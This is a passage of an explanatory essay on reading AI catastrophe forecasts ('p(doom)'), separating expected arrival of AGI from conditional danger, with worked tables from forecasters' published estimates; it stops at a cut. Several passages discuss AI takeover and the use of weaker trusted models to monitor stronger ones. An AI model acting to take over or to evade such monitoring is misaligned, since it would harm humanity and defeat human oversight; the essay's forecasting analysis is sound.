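# Telling earlier AI arrival from greater AI danger in forecasts of catastrophe by a fixed date

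## What does a "catastrophe by 2100" figure combine?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually give a probability and a date, such as a 10% chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction by 2100. This figure combines a belief about how likely very capable AI is to exist before the date with a belief about how likely that AI is to lead to catastrophe if it does exist. A change in either belief changes the figure. Readers who see only the figure often take a rise to mean that forecasters now think AI is more dangerous, when the forecasters may just expect it sooner.

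A story from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts shows how the two beliefs differ. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith retells it in a 2023 essay on how worry about AI should change as evidence comes in. A traveller in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall about two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile downstream will say so. The traveller also thinks that a waterfall, if there is one, has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill and is otherwise survivable. The chance of dying is therefore 80% of 10%, or 8%. A mile later there is no sign, so the traveller is now sure of the waterfall, and the chance of dying rises to 10%. It rises only because the traveller is now sure the waterfall exists, since the traveller has learned nothing about its height.

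The traveller could have predicted the rise. They started with an 80% chance of ending up at 10% and a 20% chance of seeing the sign and dropping to zero, which average to the original 8%. Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to someone who thinks advanced AI is more likely than not by 2070 and gives it a small chance of killing everyone. That person should expect to grow more worried as the technology comes into view, and to relax later if the danger turns out to be small. Grace's other example is a car trip at 3 pm that has a 10% chance of being cancelled. The probability of having an accident today rises as 3 pm approaches and the trip stays on, even though the roads are no more dangerous than they were that morning. It then falls during the trip as the remaining drive gets shorter.

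### Arrival, danger and their product

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Forecasters define it differently, so a forecast arrival date is hard to interpret without knowing the definition behind it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, uses a higher bar called "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave an even chance that this would be feasible by 2047.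 The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the pooled answers gave an even chance of that by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap surprised Grace and colleagues, who could not explain it but suspected the wording.

A forecaster's timeline is the spread of probability over possible arrival dates, but people usually quote only its median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that his median for "transformative AI" was 2038. By this term he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that have at least doubled the pace of science and technology. His forecast spanned a wide range, as he could not rule out arrival within nine months and thought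 a date beyond the late 2030s quite possible.

The arrival probability is the share of a timeline that falls before a chosen date. Ord's median is 2038, so his arrival probability for that date is 50%. The median does not determine the arrival probability for 2100. Two people could share Ord's median while one puts 70% on arrival by 2100 and the other 99%, and their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 would then differ even if they agreed about the danger.

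The other ingredient is conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives. "Catastrophe" needs a definition as much as AGI does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation among the usual candidates, and some forecasting questions set the threshold at the death of a tenth of the population. The choice of definition can affect the estimate more than anything else. In an imagined exchange posted under Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), two people both think it very likely that AI will take control away from humanity without killing everyone. One reports a 90% chance of doom and the other 5%, because only the first counts losing control as doom.

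With these terms in place, the by-date risk, meaning the probability of an AI catastrophe before a fixed calendar date, is approximately a product:

**by-date risk ≈ arrival probability × conditional risk**

In a report written a few years before the 2023 essay, for example, Carlsmith put 65% on sufficiently advanced AI being developed by 2070 and 5% on it causing an existential catastrophe by the same year. Dividing 5 by 65 gives a risk of just under 8%, conditional on such AI being developed. Carlsmith had not started from that conditional risk. When he worked out that his 5% implied about 92% confidence that things would be fine if such machines existed, he decided that 5% was too low.

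The product is approximate because it leaves out the risk of catastrophe if AGI does not arrive. AI well short of AGI might still cause one, though most forecasters of extinction treat that contribution as small. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart", and who puts doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The total is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%, and two of those points come from the case where GPT-6 is not scary smart. The product also leaves out any delay between arrival and catastrophe, and any difference in danger between early and late arrival, which a fuller formula has to include.

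Few forecasters calculate their figure by multiplying separate probabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that there is no standard method, and that each person's estimate is a subjective judgement about timelines, the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), the quality of governance and the ways things might go wrong. The estimate still depends partly on when the forecaster expects advanced AI to arrive.

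### Four meanings of "p(doom)"

Most such estimates are now called "p(doom)", for "probability of doom". The term began as shorthand on internet forums and spread in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. In October 2026, the economist Tim Harford (2026) called it suddenly mainstream in *The problem with P(doom)*. King complains that people use it for quite different quantities: the chance that AI kills us within five or ten years, the chance within 80 to 200 years, the chance that we die shortly after AGI appears, and "like 10 other things". Four meanings matter for interpreting a change in the figure.

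Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 is a by-date risk, as are forecasts for 2100. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* tentatively credits *The Precipice* with making "this century" a common timeframe.

A rolling-window risk covers a set number of years from the day of the forecast. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", which means by September 2036. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) quoted him accurately but a few lines later restated the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". That cuts more than half of the period, and someone who agrees with Hubinger could well give a much lower number for 2030. A rolling window also moves with the date of the forecast, so the same sentence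 posted in 2030 would cover the years to 2040.

The third usage defines p(doom) as the probability of doom given AGI, as in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some people add further conditions. Commenters on the forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* discuss the chance of doom if we build superintelligence soon, with present techniques and under present conditions. One of them objects that nobody will build it with present techniques, so the answer could greatly overstate the risk we actually face.

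Some p(doom) figures have no end date. King says that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term to mean the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future.

Grace and colleagues put three of these versions to researchers in a single survey. When no date was given, respondents put the mean probability that future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 16.2%. A separate random group, asked the same about the next 100 years, gave a mean of 14.4%. Respondents who were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist gave a mean of 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The median was 5% for all three questions.

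The last mean is odd because, if catastrophe requires such machines, assuming they exist can only raise its probability, yet the conditional answer was the lowest. The questions also differed in other ways, since the conditional one made respondents divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Wording had a similar effect elsewhere in the survey, where a question restricted to catastrophes from *losing control* of AI drew a mean of 19.4%, higher than the mean for the broader question that includes them. A difference of a few points between two people's p(doom) may therefore reflect only the wording of the question.

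A single forecaster with consistent beliefs can still give very different values for the four numbers. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum describes people who doubt that current language models will lead to AGI but expect real AGI to be hard to align. Suppose such a person puts 5% on AGI within ten years, 75% by 2100 and 95% ever, and puts the risk of extinction given AGI at 40%, whenever it arrives. Suppose also that any extinction would follow soon after AGI, and that lesser AI poses no such threat.

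| Meaning of "p(doom)" | Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window | Extinction within ten years of today? | 5% × 40% | 2% |
| By-date | Extinction before 2100? | 75% × 40% | 30% |
| Undated | Extinction ever? | 95% × 40% | 38% |
| Conditional on AGI | Extinction if AGI arrives? | 40% | 40% |

A journalist could truthfully report this person's p(doom) as 2% or as 40%. If the same person became certain that AGI would arrive within the decade, every row would show 40%. The ten-year figure would rise twentyfold even though the person's view of how dangerous AGI is had not changed.

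### The mistaken inference

By-date risk is the product of arrival probability and conditional risk, so a rise in it shows that at least one of the two has risen, but not which. Conditional risk may even have fallen. Suppose a forecaster's arrival probability doubles from 30% to 60% while their conditional risk drops from 20% to 15%, perhaps because safety research has gone well. Their by-date risk rises from 6% to 9%, and a headline about growing fear of AI would be wrong, because they now think AI is less dangerous if it arrives.

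The opposite mistake is to infer from a fall in the figure that the forecaster thinks AI is safer. Suppose a forecaster lowers the probability that AGI arrives by 2100 from 60% to 30%, but raises the probability of catastrophe if it does from 20% to 30%. The probability of catastrophe by 2100 falls from 12% to 9% because AGI is less likely to arrive by then, even though the forecaster now thinks it is 50% more dangerous.

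The extra worry is still rational. The traveller who passes the spot where the sign should have been is more likely to die than a mile earlier, and has good reason to look for the bank. The mistake is to conclude that the waterfall itself is more dangerous. Conditional risk can still change when timelines shorten, however. Carlsmith points out that the river story works only because the traveller cannot hear from a distance whether the fall is large or small. News about AI is often less clear-cut, because an impressive new model can bring AGI closer while its behaviour also reveals something about how controllable its successors will be. Both factors may then have changed, and the by-date figure alone cannot separate them.

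One commenter on King's essay proposed replacing "p(doom)" with two numbers, p(agi) and p(doom | agi), the probability of doom given AGI. Another doubted that this would make the estimates better founded, and found an explanation of how a development raises or lowers the risk more persuasive than any adjustment to an arbitrary-looking number. That doubt is fair, because splitting a guess in two adds no evidence. But the split would show readers which guess had changed, provided that p(agi) comes with a date. Without one, a forecaster who moved their expected date for AGI from 2090 to 2030 might report the same two numbers as before.

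## Why does the figure move when only the expected arrival date moves?

A forecaster who moves the expected arrival of AGI from 2090 to 2030 will usually report a higher risk of catastrophe by 2100, even if they think AGI is just as dangerous as before. Multiplying the probability that AGI arrives by the risk if it does explains only part of the rise, because this assigns the same risk to AGI arriving in 2031 and in 2099. A fuller formula has a separate term for each possible arrival date.

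It needs a fixed end date, called the horizon, such as the end of 2100. For each year up to the horizon, the forecaster multiplies three probabilities: the chance that AGI arrives in that year, the chance that it leads to catastrophe if it arrives then, and the chance that such a catastrophe comes before the horizon. By-date risk is the sum of the results:

**R(H) = Σ a(t) × c(t) × d(t, H), summed over every year t up to H**

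Here H is the horizon and R(H) is the by-date risk. The chance that AGI arrives in year t is a(t), and these chances make up the forecaster's timeline. The conditional risk for arrival in year t is c(t), and its values for all possible dates form a risk schedule. The chance that a catastrophe following arrival in year t comes by the horizon, given that it comes at all, is d(t, H). If conditional risk is the same for every date and any catastrophe follows arrival at once, the formula reduces to arrival probability times conditional risk. Both the full formula and this simpler product leave out any catastrophe that AI causes without AGI.

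### What an earlier timeline changes

Expecting AGI earlier raises the probability that it arrives before the forecast's end date, which raises the forecast risk of catastrophe by that date. The effect shrinks as arrival by then becomes nearly certain. Someone who already gives AGI a 97% chance of arriving by 2100 can raise that by at most three percentage points. If they put the risk of catastrophe given AGI at 10%, this adds at most 0.3 points to their forecast. They could move their median arrival date a decade earlier and barely change their figure for 2100.

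Forecasters may also believe that conditional risk differs between early and late arrival, whether or not it really does. Suppose another forecaster is certain that AGI will come before 2100 and puts the risk at 20% if it comes before 2050 and 10% if it comes later. Raising the chance of early arrival from 30% to 70% increases the total from 13% to 17%, although neither conditional risk has changed. The same shift would lower the total for a forecaster who thought late AGI was more dangerous.

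Finally, earlier arrival leaves more time for things to go wrong before the horizon. Suppose AGI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, spread evenly over the 20 years after it arrives, or half a percentage point a year. If AGI arrives in 2090, only ten of those years come before 2100, so the risk by then is 5%. If it arrives in 2040, all 20 years count and the risk is 10%. The forecast doubles even though AGI is equally dangerous in both cases and was certain to arrive before 2100. Moving arrival from 2040 to 2030 adds nothing, because all 20 years already fall before 2100.

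### The delay between arrival and catastrophe

The length of the delay depends on which event counts as the catastrophe. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) separates several dates that people may mean by AI timelines, including when a given capability arrives, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, when AI is visibly in charge, and when every human is dead. These could be many years apart. If humanity passed the point of no return in 2095 and the last person died in 2120, a forecast of permanent disempowerment by 2100 would have come true, but a forecast of extinction by 2100 would not.

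Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has made rough estimates of part of this gap. He guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, on average, and would have a 25% chance of leading to human extinction within 300 years. He imagines most of the deaths coming within a few years but says extinction could take considerably longer. On those estimates, a takeover in 2090 would count towards a forecast of takeover by 2100, but any extinction it led to could come too late to count towards a forecast of extinction by the same date.

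Subtracting one published median from another usually overestimates the delay between two milestones. Greenblatt explains why in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering. One of his milestones is the point at which a leading AI company would do better to dismiss all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. A later one is AI that beats top human experts at practically everything they can do remotely. His medians for the two are about three and a half years apart, but if the earlier milestone comes before 2035, he expects the later one to follow after about 1.75 years.

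The discrepancy arises because each step has some chance of taking a very long time. Suppose two steps happen in sequence, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking 20. The median for each step is two years, but the chance that both take two years is only 36%, so the median for finishing both is 22 years. Subtracting the first step's median from that total gives 20 years for the second step, even though it has a 60% chance of taking two. Greenblatt adds that the steps are not independent in practice, since he expects faster progress after the first milestone if that milestone comes early.

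He gave a similar answer in an August 2026 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*. He expected full automation of AI research in about 2030 or 2031 and AI that outperforms people at every job in about 2033, but said that once he saw AI research fully automated, he would probably expect AI to outperform people at every job within a year. Using the two- or three-year gap between those medians in the formula would place some catastrophes after the forecast's fixed date and so underestimate the risk by that date.

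### A worked schedule

Few forecasters have published a risk schedule. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, did so in 2022 when answering a question on the Effective Altruism Forum about how AI risk varies with timelines. He put the overall probability of existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%. He divided the other 50% among three ways things could go well: alignment turns out to be fairly easy (10 points), it is solved mainly through hard technical work (20), or it is solved through technical work with a lot of help from governance and coordination (20). He thought extra time would matter most where success depended mainly on technical work. He then translated these intuitions "very roughly" into a conditional risk for each of five arrival periods.

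Suppose Lifland had kept those conditional risks but adopted a much earlier timeline. The weights for the earlier timeline are invented.

| AGI arrives | Conditional risk | Lifland's weight | Contribution | Earlier weight (invented) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 1% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 40% | 24% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% | 35% | 19.25% |
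| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 14% | 7% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1% | 10% | 4.5% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **50.45%** | **100%** | **55.4%** |

The probability of AGI before 2030 rises from 9% to 41%, but the total rises by only about five points. It could not have risen much further. Lifland's weights add up to 100%, so his forecast assumes that AGI arrives eventually, and the total is a weighted average of the five conditional risks. Those risks are all between 45% and 65%, so the total must be too, whatever the timeline. Even if AGI were certain to arrive between 2025 and 2030, the total would be only 60%.

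Counting only the risk from AGI that arrives before some date gives a very different impression of the same revision.

| Risk from AGI arriving | Lifland's weights | Earlier weights | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 5.5% | 24.7% | 4.5 times |
| Before 2040 | 20.9% | 43.9% | 2.1 times |
| Before 2060 | 33.4% | 50.9% | 1.5 times |
| At any date | 50.5% | 55.4% | 1.1 times |

The risk of catastrophe by 2040 doubles, almost entirely because the probability of AI arriving by then rises from 37% to 76%. The average risk given arrival by 2040 hardly changes, going from about 56% to 58%. The undated risk rises by only a tenth, so how large the effect of a change in timelines looks depends on the horizon chosen.

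These are risks from AGI that *arrives* before a given date, and the catastrophe itself might come later. Lifland told a reader that he was not confident the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. A delay between arrival and catastrophe makes the risk by a near date even more sensitive to when AGI arrives. Suppose every catastrophe comes exactly five years after AGI, and arrivals fall evenly within each of Lifland's periods. Then only AGI that arrives by 2035 can cause a catastrophe by 2040. The risk by 2040 is about 13% on Lifland's weights and 34% on the earlier ones, a 2.6-fold increase, compared with 2.1-fold without the delay.

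### Timeline revisions at near and far horizons

The invented weights are no longer far-fetched. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In 2022 Lifland had put 9% on AGI before 2030. The comparison is loose, because the 2022 answer did not define AGI and the 2026 range covers several people's forecasts. The biggest reason for the 2026 revision was a report from METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. That is evidence about speed, and anyone who changed only their timeline in response would raise their forecast of catastrophe by 2030 much more than their forecast for 2100.

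When Greenblatt revised his forecast for full automation of AI research and development, his probability for the nearer date fell proportionally more than his probability for the later one. He treats full automation as the point where dismissing every human researcher would slow a company's progress by only about 5%. At the start of 2025, he put the probability of reaching it at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. By August, as he explains in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he had lowered these to 15% and 45%, relative drops of two fifths and one tenth.

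His reasons explain the uneven fall. He had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible, and it had not happened. The milestone he looked for on the way to full automation was AI that could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He calculated that the length of task AI could handle would have to double every 96 days to reach it. That length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, and more slowly before that. The slower pace counted heavily against automation by 2029 but left plenty of time before 2033. He saw a reasonable case for *raising* the 2033 figure, since another year of steady growth made the trend more trustworthy, but he did not think this outweighed the disappointing news.

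In spring 2026 he reversed the nearer revision. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI had beaten his expectations several times in a row, and he had seen AI complete large software projects that would take people months or years, if the results were easy to check. He now put full automation by the end of 2028 at perhaps 26%, which he described as almost double his earlier 15%. He warned that his guesses were not very stable and had shifted noticeably within the previous week.

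The end of 2028 is the start of 2029, so these three forecasts are for the same date. We can see how they would affect a risk forecast by assuming that full automation carries a 20% risk of AI takeover and that any takeover follows almost immediately. The 20% is invented and the assumption of no delay is generous, but any fixed conditional risk would give the same proportions.

| Greenblatt's forecast made | Full automation by end of 2028 | Implied takeover risk by then |
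|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 5% |
| August 2025 | 15% | 3% |
| Spring 2026 | 26% | 5.2% |

Someone following the last column would have seen worry about AI fall by 40% and then rise by more than 70%, ending slightly above where it began. The forecaster's view of the danger of automated AI research would have stayed the same throughout. Greenblatt's main stated reasons for his spring revision were what AI could do, how well people were using it and how much computing power would go into training, not whether the resulting systems would be safe.

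### Windows that move with the calendar

A rolling-window risk can change even when the timeline does not. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2050, with every year equally likely, and that its arrival carries a 10% risk of immediate catastrophe. The next ten years run to 2033 and include three of the 20 possible arrival years, so the chance of arrival is 15% and the risk of catastrophe is 1.5%. In 2028, the next ten years run to 2038 and include eight of the 20 years, so the risk rises to 4% even though the forecaster has learned nothing new and changed no belief.

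After 2030 the forecaster does learn something each year that AGI fails to arrive, because the remaining probability has to go to the years that are left. If nothing else changes, the forecasts develop like this:

| Forecast made at the start of | Within ten years | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2028 | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| 2035, with no AGI yet | 6.7% | 3.3% | 10% |
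| 2040, with no AGI yet | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The same beliefs produce a rising figure, a falling figure and a constant one. The ten-year figure can rise steadily without the forecaster making a mistake, because each ten-year forecast covers a different decade. When forecasts are about a single event, a rational forecaster's possible later forecasts should average out to the present one, as the boat traveller's did. The forecast for 2040 follows this rule, because the fall to 3.3% in 2035 balances the chance that AGI has arrived by then and caused a catastrophe.

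A rolling-window figure can therefore stay constant even when the forecaster has changed their mind. To still say 1.5% in 2028, the forecaster would have had to push their whole timeline back by five years or cut the conditional risk from 10% to under 4%.

A rolling-window figure is therefore hard to use unless we know when it was given. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI extinction risk, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity "in the next 20 years". It does not date the remark, so we don't know when the 20 years end. It also quotes Hinton as saying in April 2024 that the "existential threat" was above 50%, with no period given. A person could hold both views, even though the second figure is more than five times the first, if they thought most of the danger lay more than 20 years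 away.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He answered in 2026 that he put AI takeover in that period at about 35%, and that takeover was the main reason he expected mass deaths in the next decade. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt's guesses about what would follow. Multiplying 35% by Greenblatt's 25% gives a probability of about 9% that AI takes over by 2036 and humanity dies out as a result. The ten-year extinction risk from takeover must be lower, because the 25% allows 300 years for the extinction. How much lower depends on the delay between takeover and extinction.

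The 35% figure also doesn't show how much of it depends on the timeline. Ignoring any delay between arrival and takeover, it could come from a 50% chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by 2036 and a 70% chance of takeover if it does, or from certainty about arrival and a 35% chance of takeover. Someone with the first set of beliefs would double their figure to 70% if they became sure that such AI would arrive by 2036. Someone with the second set is already sure, so their figure would rise only if they came to think AI was more dangerous.

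The expected arrival date matters even more when a forecast covers only a year. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, the alignment researcher put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He said the situation had moved from a hypothetical future risk to a severe risk in the next six to twelve months.

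The 10%, unlike the one-in-three chance, allows for the possibility that developers slow down, so dividing it by a third to get a conditional risk of 30% would mix different assumptions. Christiano thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Assuming that a takeover within the year would require superintelligence within the year, his conditional risk in that case must be well above 30%. Even that would understate the eventual danger, since superintelligence that arrived in the eleventh month would have only a month to take over before the year ended.

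Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that a week before the interview, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years. A high risk over three years is consistent with a 10% risk over one, because the longer window gives superintelligence two more years to arrive and to act.

A forecast can also count its years from the arrival of AI. In 2023 Christiano gave one such estimate, of the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built. The window covers the same ten years after arrival, whenever the forecast is made and whenever AI arrives. A new timeline can therefore change the estimate only if the forecaster thinks the danger of powerful AI depends on when it arrives.

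## Does earlier arrival itself make catastrophe more likely?

Many forecasters think AGI would be more dangerous if it came sooner. When such a forecaster shortens their timeline, they put more probability on the dates they consider most dangerous, so readers who take the shorter timeline as a sign of danger are partly right.

Learning that AI is harder to control than people had thought would raise the risk for every arrival date. A shorter timeline only moves probability from later dates to earlier ones, so its effect on average conditional risk depends on how much the risk differs between them. There is no effect if the risk is the same for every date, but the effect can be large if the risk changes sharply with the date.

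### Arguments about the date

The most common reason for expecting early AGI to be worse is that safety research takes time. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce that risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, the risk is 42% if superintelligence arrives in 2030 and 12% if it arrives in 2060. The constant rate is also a guess. Progress might slow once researchers have solved the easier problems, or speed up as more people join the field and learn which techniques the first superintelligence will use. McAleese called the estimates very uncertain and aimed only for accuracy within a factor of ten, which was enough to compare AI with other existential risks.

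In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also assumes that the risk at launch falls gradually as safety work advances, but he tries many starting risks and rates of progress instead of estimating them. Both writers weigh this fall in risk against other dangers people face while waiting, such as disease or engineered pandemics. Those dangers matter for deciding whether to wait, but they don't count toward a forecast of AI catastrophe.

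The pace of progress may matter as much as the date. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers race, safety researchers have less time to study AI systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Competition also gives companies a reason to move people and AI labour from safety to capabilities. On this argument, steady progress to AGI in 2035 could be safer than a long lull followed by a sprint to AGI in 2050.

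*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and concludes that AI takeover is less likely in the later ones. Society would have put more money and people into preventing takeover and would have learned more. Forethought also expects that progress after automation would probably be slower in the later worlds, because late arrival and slow progress would both follow if each improvement in AI were hard to achieve. Slower progress would reduce the risk because the most promising safeguards use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, and these safeguards work less well if the stronger models become far more capable.

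Part of the slope therefore comes from what late arrival would reveal about AI, not from what people would do with the extra years, so the reason for a timeline change matters. Forecasters who move their AGI date earlier because improvements have proved easier than expected have grounds to expect faster progress after AGI too. Those grounds are weaker if the date moved because companies are buying more chips, although safety researchers lose the same number of years in both cases.

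Other arguments suggest a flat schedule, or even one that rises with time. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* sets out the case that only the last few years before AGI count, because researchers can do little to align a kind of AI nobody has imagined yet. Researchers would then have about as much useful time if AGI were built from language models in five years as if it were built from an unknown design in fifteen. Waiting could even increase the danger by creating a "hardware overhang". If computers kept improving while AI designs did not, developers could scale up the next breakthrough very quickly.

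Forethought's most convincing reason to think earlier arrival may be safer is that present systems may be unusually safe. Developers first train them on human text, which gives them a deep understanding of human values, and it would be much harder to instil such values in AI that had learned from scratch to win strategy games. The sooner superintelligence comes, the more likely it is to descend from present systems.

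Rivalry between countries could also grow with time. The post *Are short timelines actually bad?* suggests that China might be a bigger player if the boom in language models had come ten years later, and that coordinating between countries is much harder than coordinating within one. A commenter replied that this matters if the alternative is AGI in 30 years, but not much if the alternative is AGI in ten. The post's author would have slowed AI progress anyway. Forethought also expects China to have more influence if AGI comes later, but counts this as making a future *without* AI takeover worse. That effect belongs in conditional risk only if the forecaster's definition of catastrophe includes permanent authoritarian rule.

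*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI company that may slow down or pause. During a delay the company learns more about safety, which reduces the hazards from every stronger AI system it builds later. But it also spends more months at each level of capability, and hazards add up month by month. Its stock of chips keeps growing too, so it reaches each later level with more computing power. Whether delay reduces the total risk depends on which effects are larger.

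Few people have estimated the size of the overall effect. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, whose overall p(doom) is 20%, sees a 20-point difference between giving a really good alignment team plenty of computing power and years to work, and rushing a mediocre team that the company treats as an afterthought. That difference also reflects talent, computing power and the company's attitude, so he presumably thinks time alone accounts for less than 20 points.

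Alexander also puts a 40% chance on the US and China agreeing to a well-designed pause before it is too late to stop AI, but he thinks the risk without a pause is only a few points above 20%. He expects that a pause would mostly postpone the danger, maybe for centuries. A delay that long would sharply reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2100 but barely change the risk of it ever happening.

### Published risk schedules

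Lifland, posting as elifland (2022), asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two online forums, to estimate the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, given that AGI arrives in a particular period. His poll, *Forecasting thread*, covered five periods, and his own answers fell from 65% for AGI before 2025 to 45% for AGI after 2060. Each period drew between 40 and 43 votes. One participant accidentally voted twice, but removing the extra votes changes no median by more than one percentage point.

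In October 2022 the poll also became a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). Metaculus has displayed values of 50%, 50%, 28%, 16% and 15%, from the earliest arrival period to the latest. These appeared under the heading "My Prediction", so they could have been starting values for visitors to adjust rather than the crowd's forecasts.

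The last three values are unlikely to be starting values, since there would be little reason to set a different one for each period. The blog post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives a range of 50% to 9.3% for the same question. The top value matches, but the bottom value differs, which suggests that the figures changed as people made forecasts. The downward slope therefore probably reflects the crowd's forecasts. The two values of 50% are less certain to do so, because a platform might show 50% where it had no forecast.

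| AGI arrives | Poll median | Middle half of poll votes | Lowest and highest poll votes | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 87% | 74–95% | 3–99% | 50% |
| 2025–2030 | 75% | 53–90% | 3–99% | 50% |
| 2030–2040 | 65% | 41–75% | 3–96% | 28% |
| 2040–2060 | 46% | 25–56% | 2–87% | 16% |
| After 2060 | 34% | 15–45% | 2–63% | 15% |

Both groups thought AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived earlier. In the poll, all but two of the people who voted on more than one period gave a lower risk for the latest period they voted on than for the earliest. Greenblatt's estimate fell from 53% for AGI in 2025–2030 to 28% for AGI after 2060. Katja Grace's fell from 12% to 4% over the same periods, a proportionally larger drop. One of the two exceptions gave 28% for AGI before 2025 and 63% for AGI after 2060.

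The votes differed much more from person to person than from period to period. The median fell by 53 points between the first period and the last, but votes for 2030–2040 alone were up to 93 points apart. The voters had also chosen to answer a poll about AI risk on forums where many people worry about it. Metaculus draws a wider crowd, but *Is it so much to ask* relays reasons to distrust its forecasts of existential risk. Forecasters have no incentive to do well on these questions, and some have joked about betting low because nobody will be around to score them if they are wrong.

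We can apply each schedule to the two timelines from the earlier worked example. Lifland's 2022 timeline gives a 9% chance of AGI before 2030, and the invented one, in which AGI tends to arrive earlier, gives a 41% chance. Both timelines assume that AGI arrives eventually, so the undated risk can rise only because early AGI is more dangerous.

| Schedule | Undated risk, Lifland's timeline | Undated risk, earlier timeline | Increase |
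|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| Lifland's | 50.5% | 55.4% | 1.1 times |
| Poll medians | 49.5% | 63.3% | 1.3 times |
| Metaculus | 22% | 34% | 1.5 times |

Someone who accepted the Metaculus schedule and adopted the earlier timeline could truthfully say that AGI was now about 50% more likely to end in catastrophe, even though all they had learned about AI was when to expect it.

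For a near date, however, the higher probability of arrival accounts for most of the rise in risk. The earlier timeline raises the probability of AGI by 2040 from 37% to 76%, so with a flat schedule the risk from AGI arriving by then would be multiplied by 2.1. With the Metaculus schedule, the risk rises from 12% to 30%, a factor of about 2.5, so the slope makes the multiplier only about a fifth larger.

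### Slow and rapid progress to 2030

A survey of experts seems to show a much larger effect of speed. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts and skilled forecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. In the ninth wave of the survey, in May and June 2026, it asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Respondents answered for two versions of the future. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and with rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

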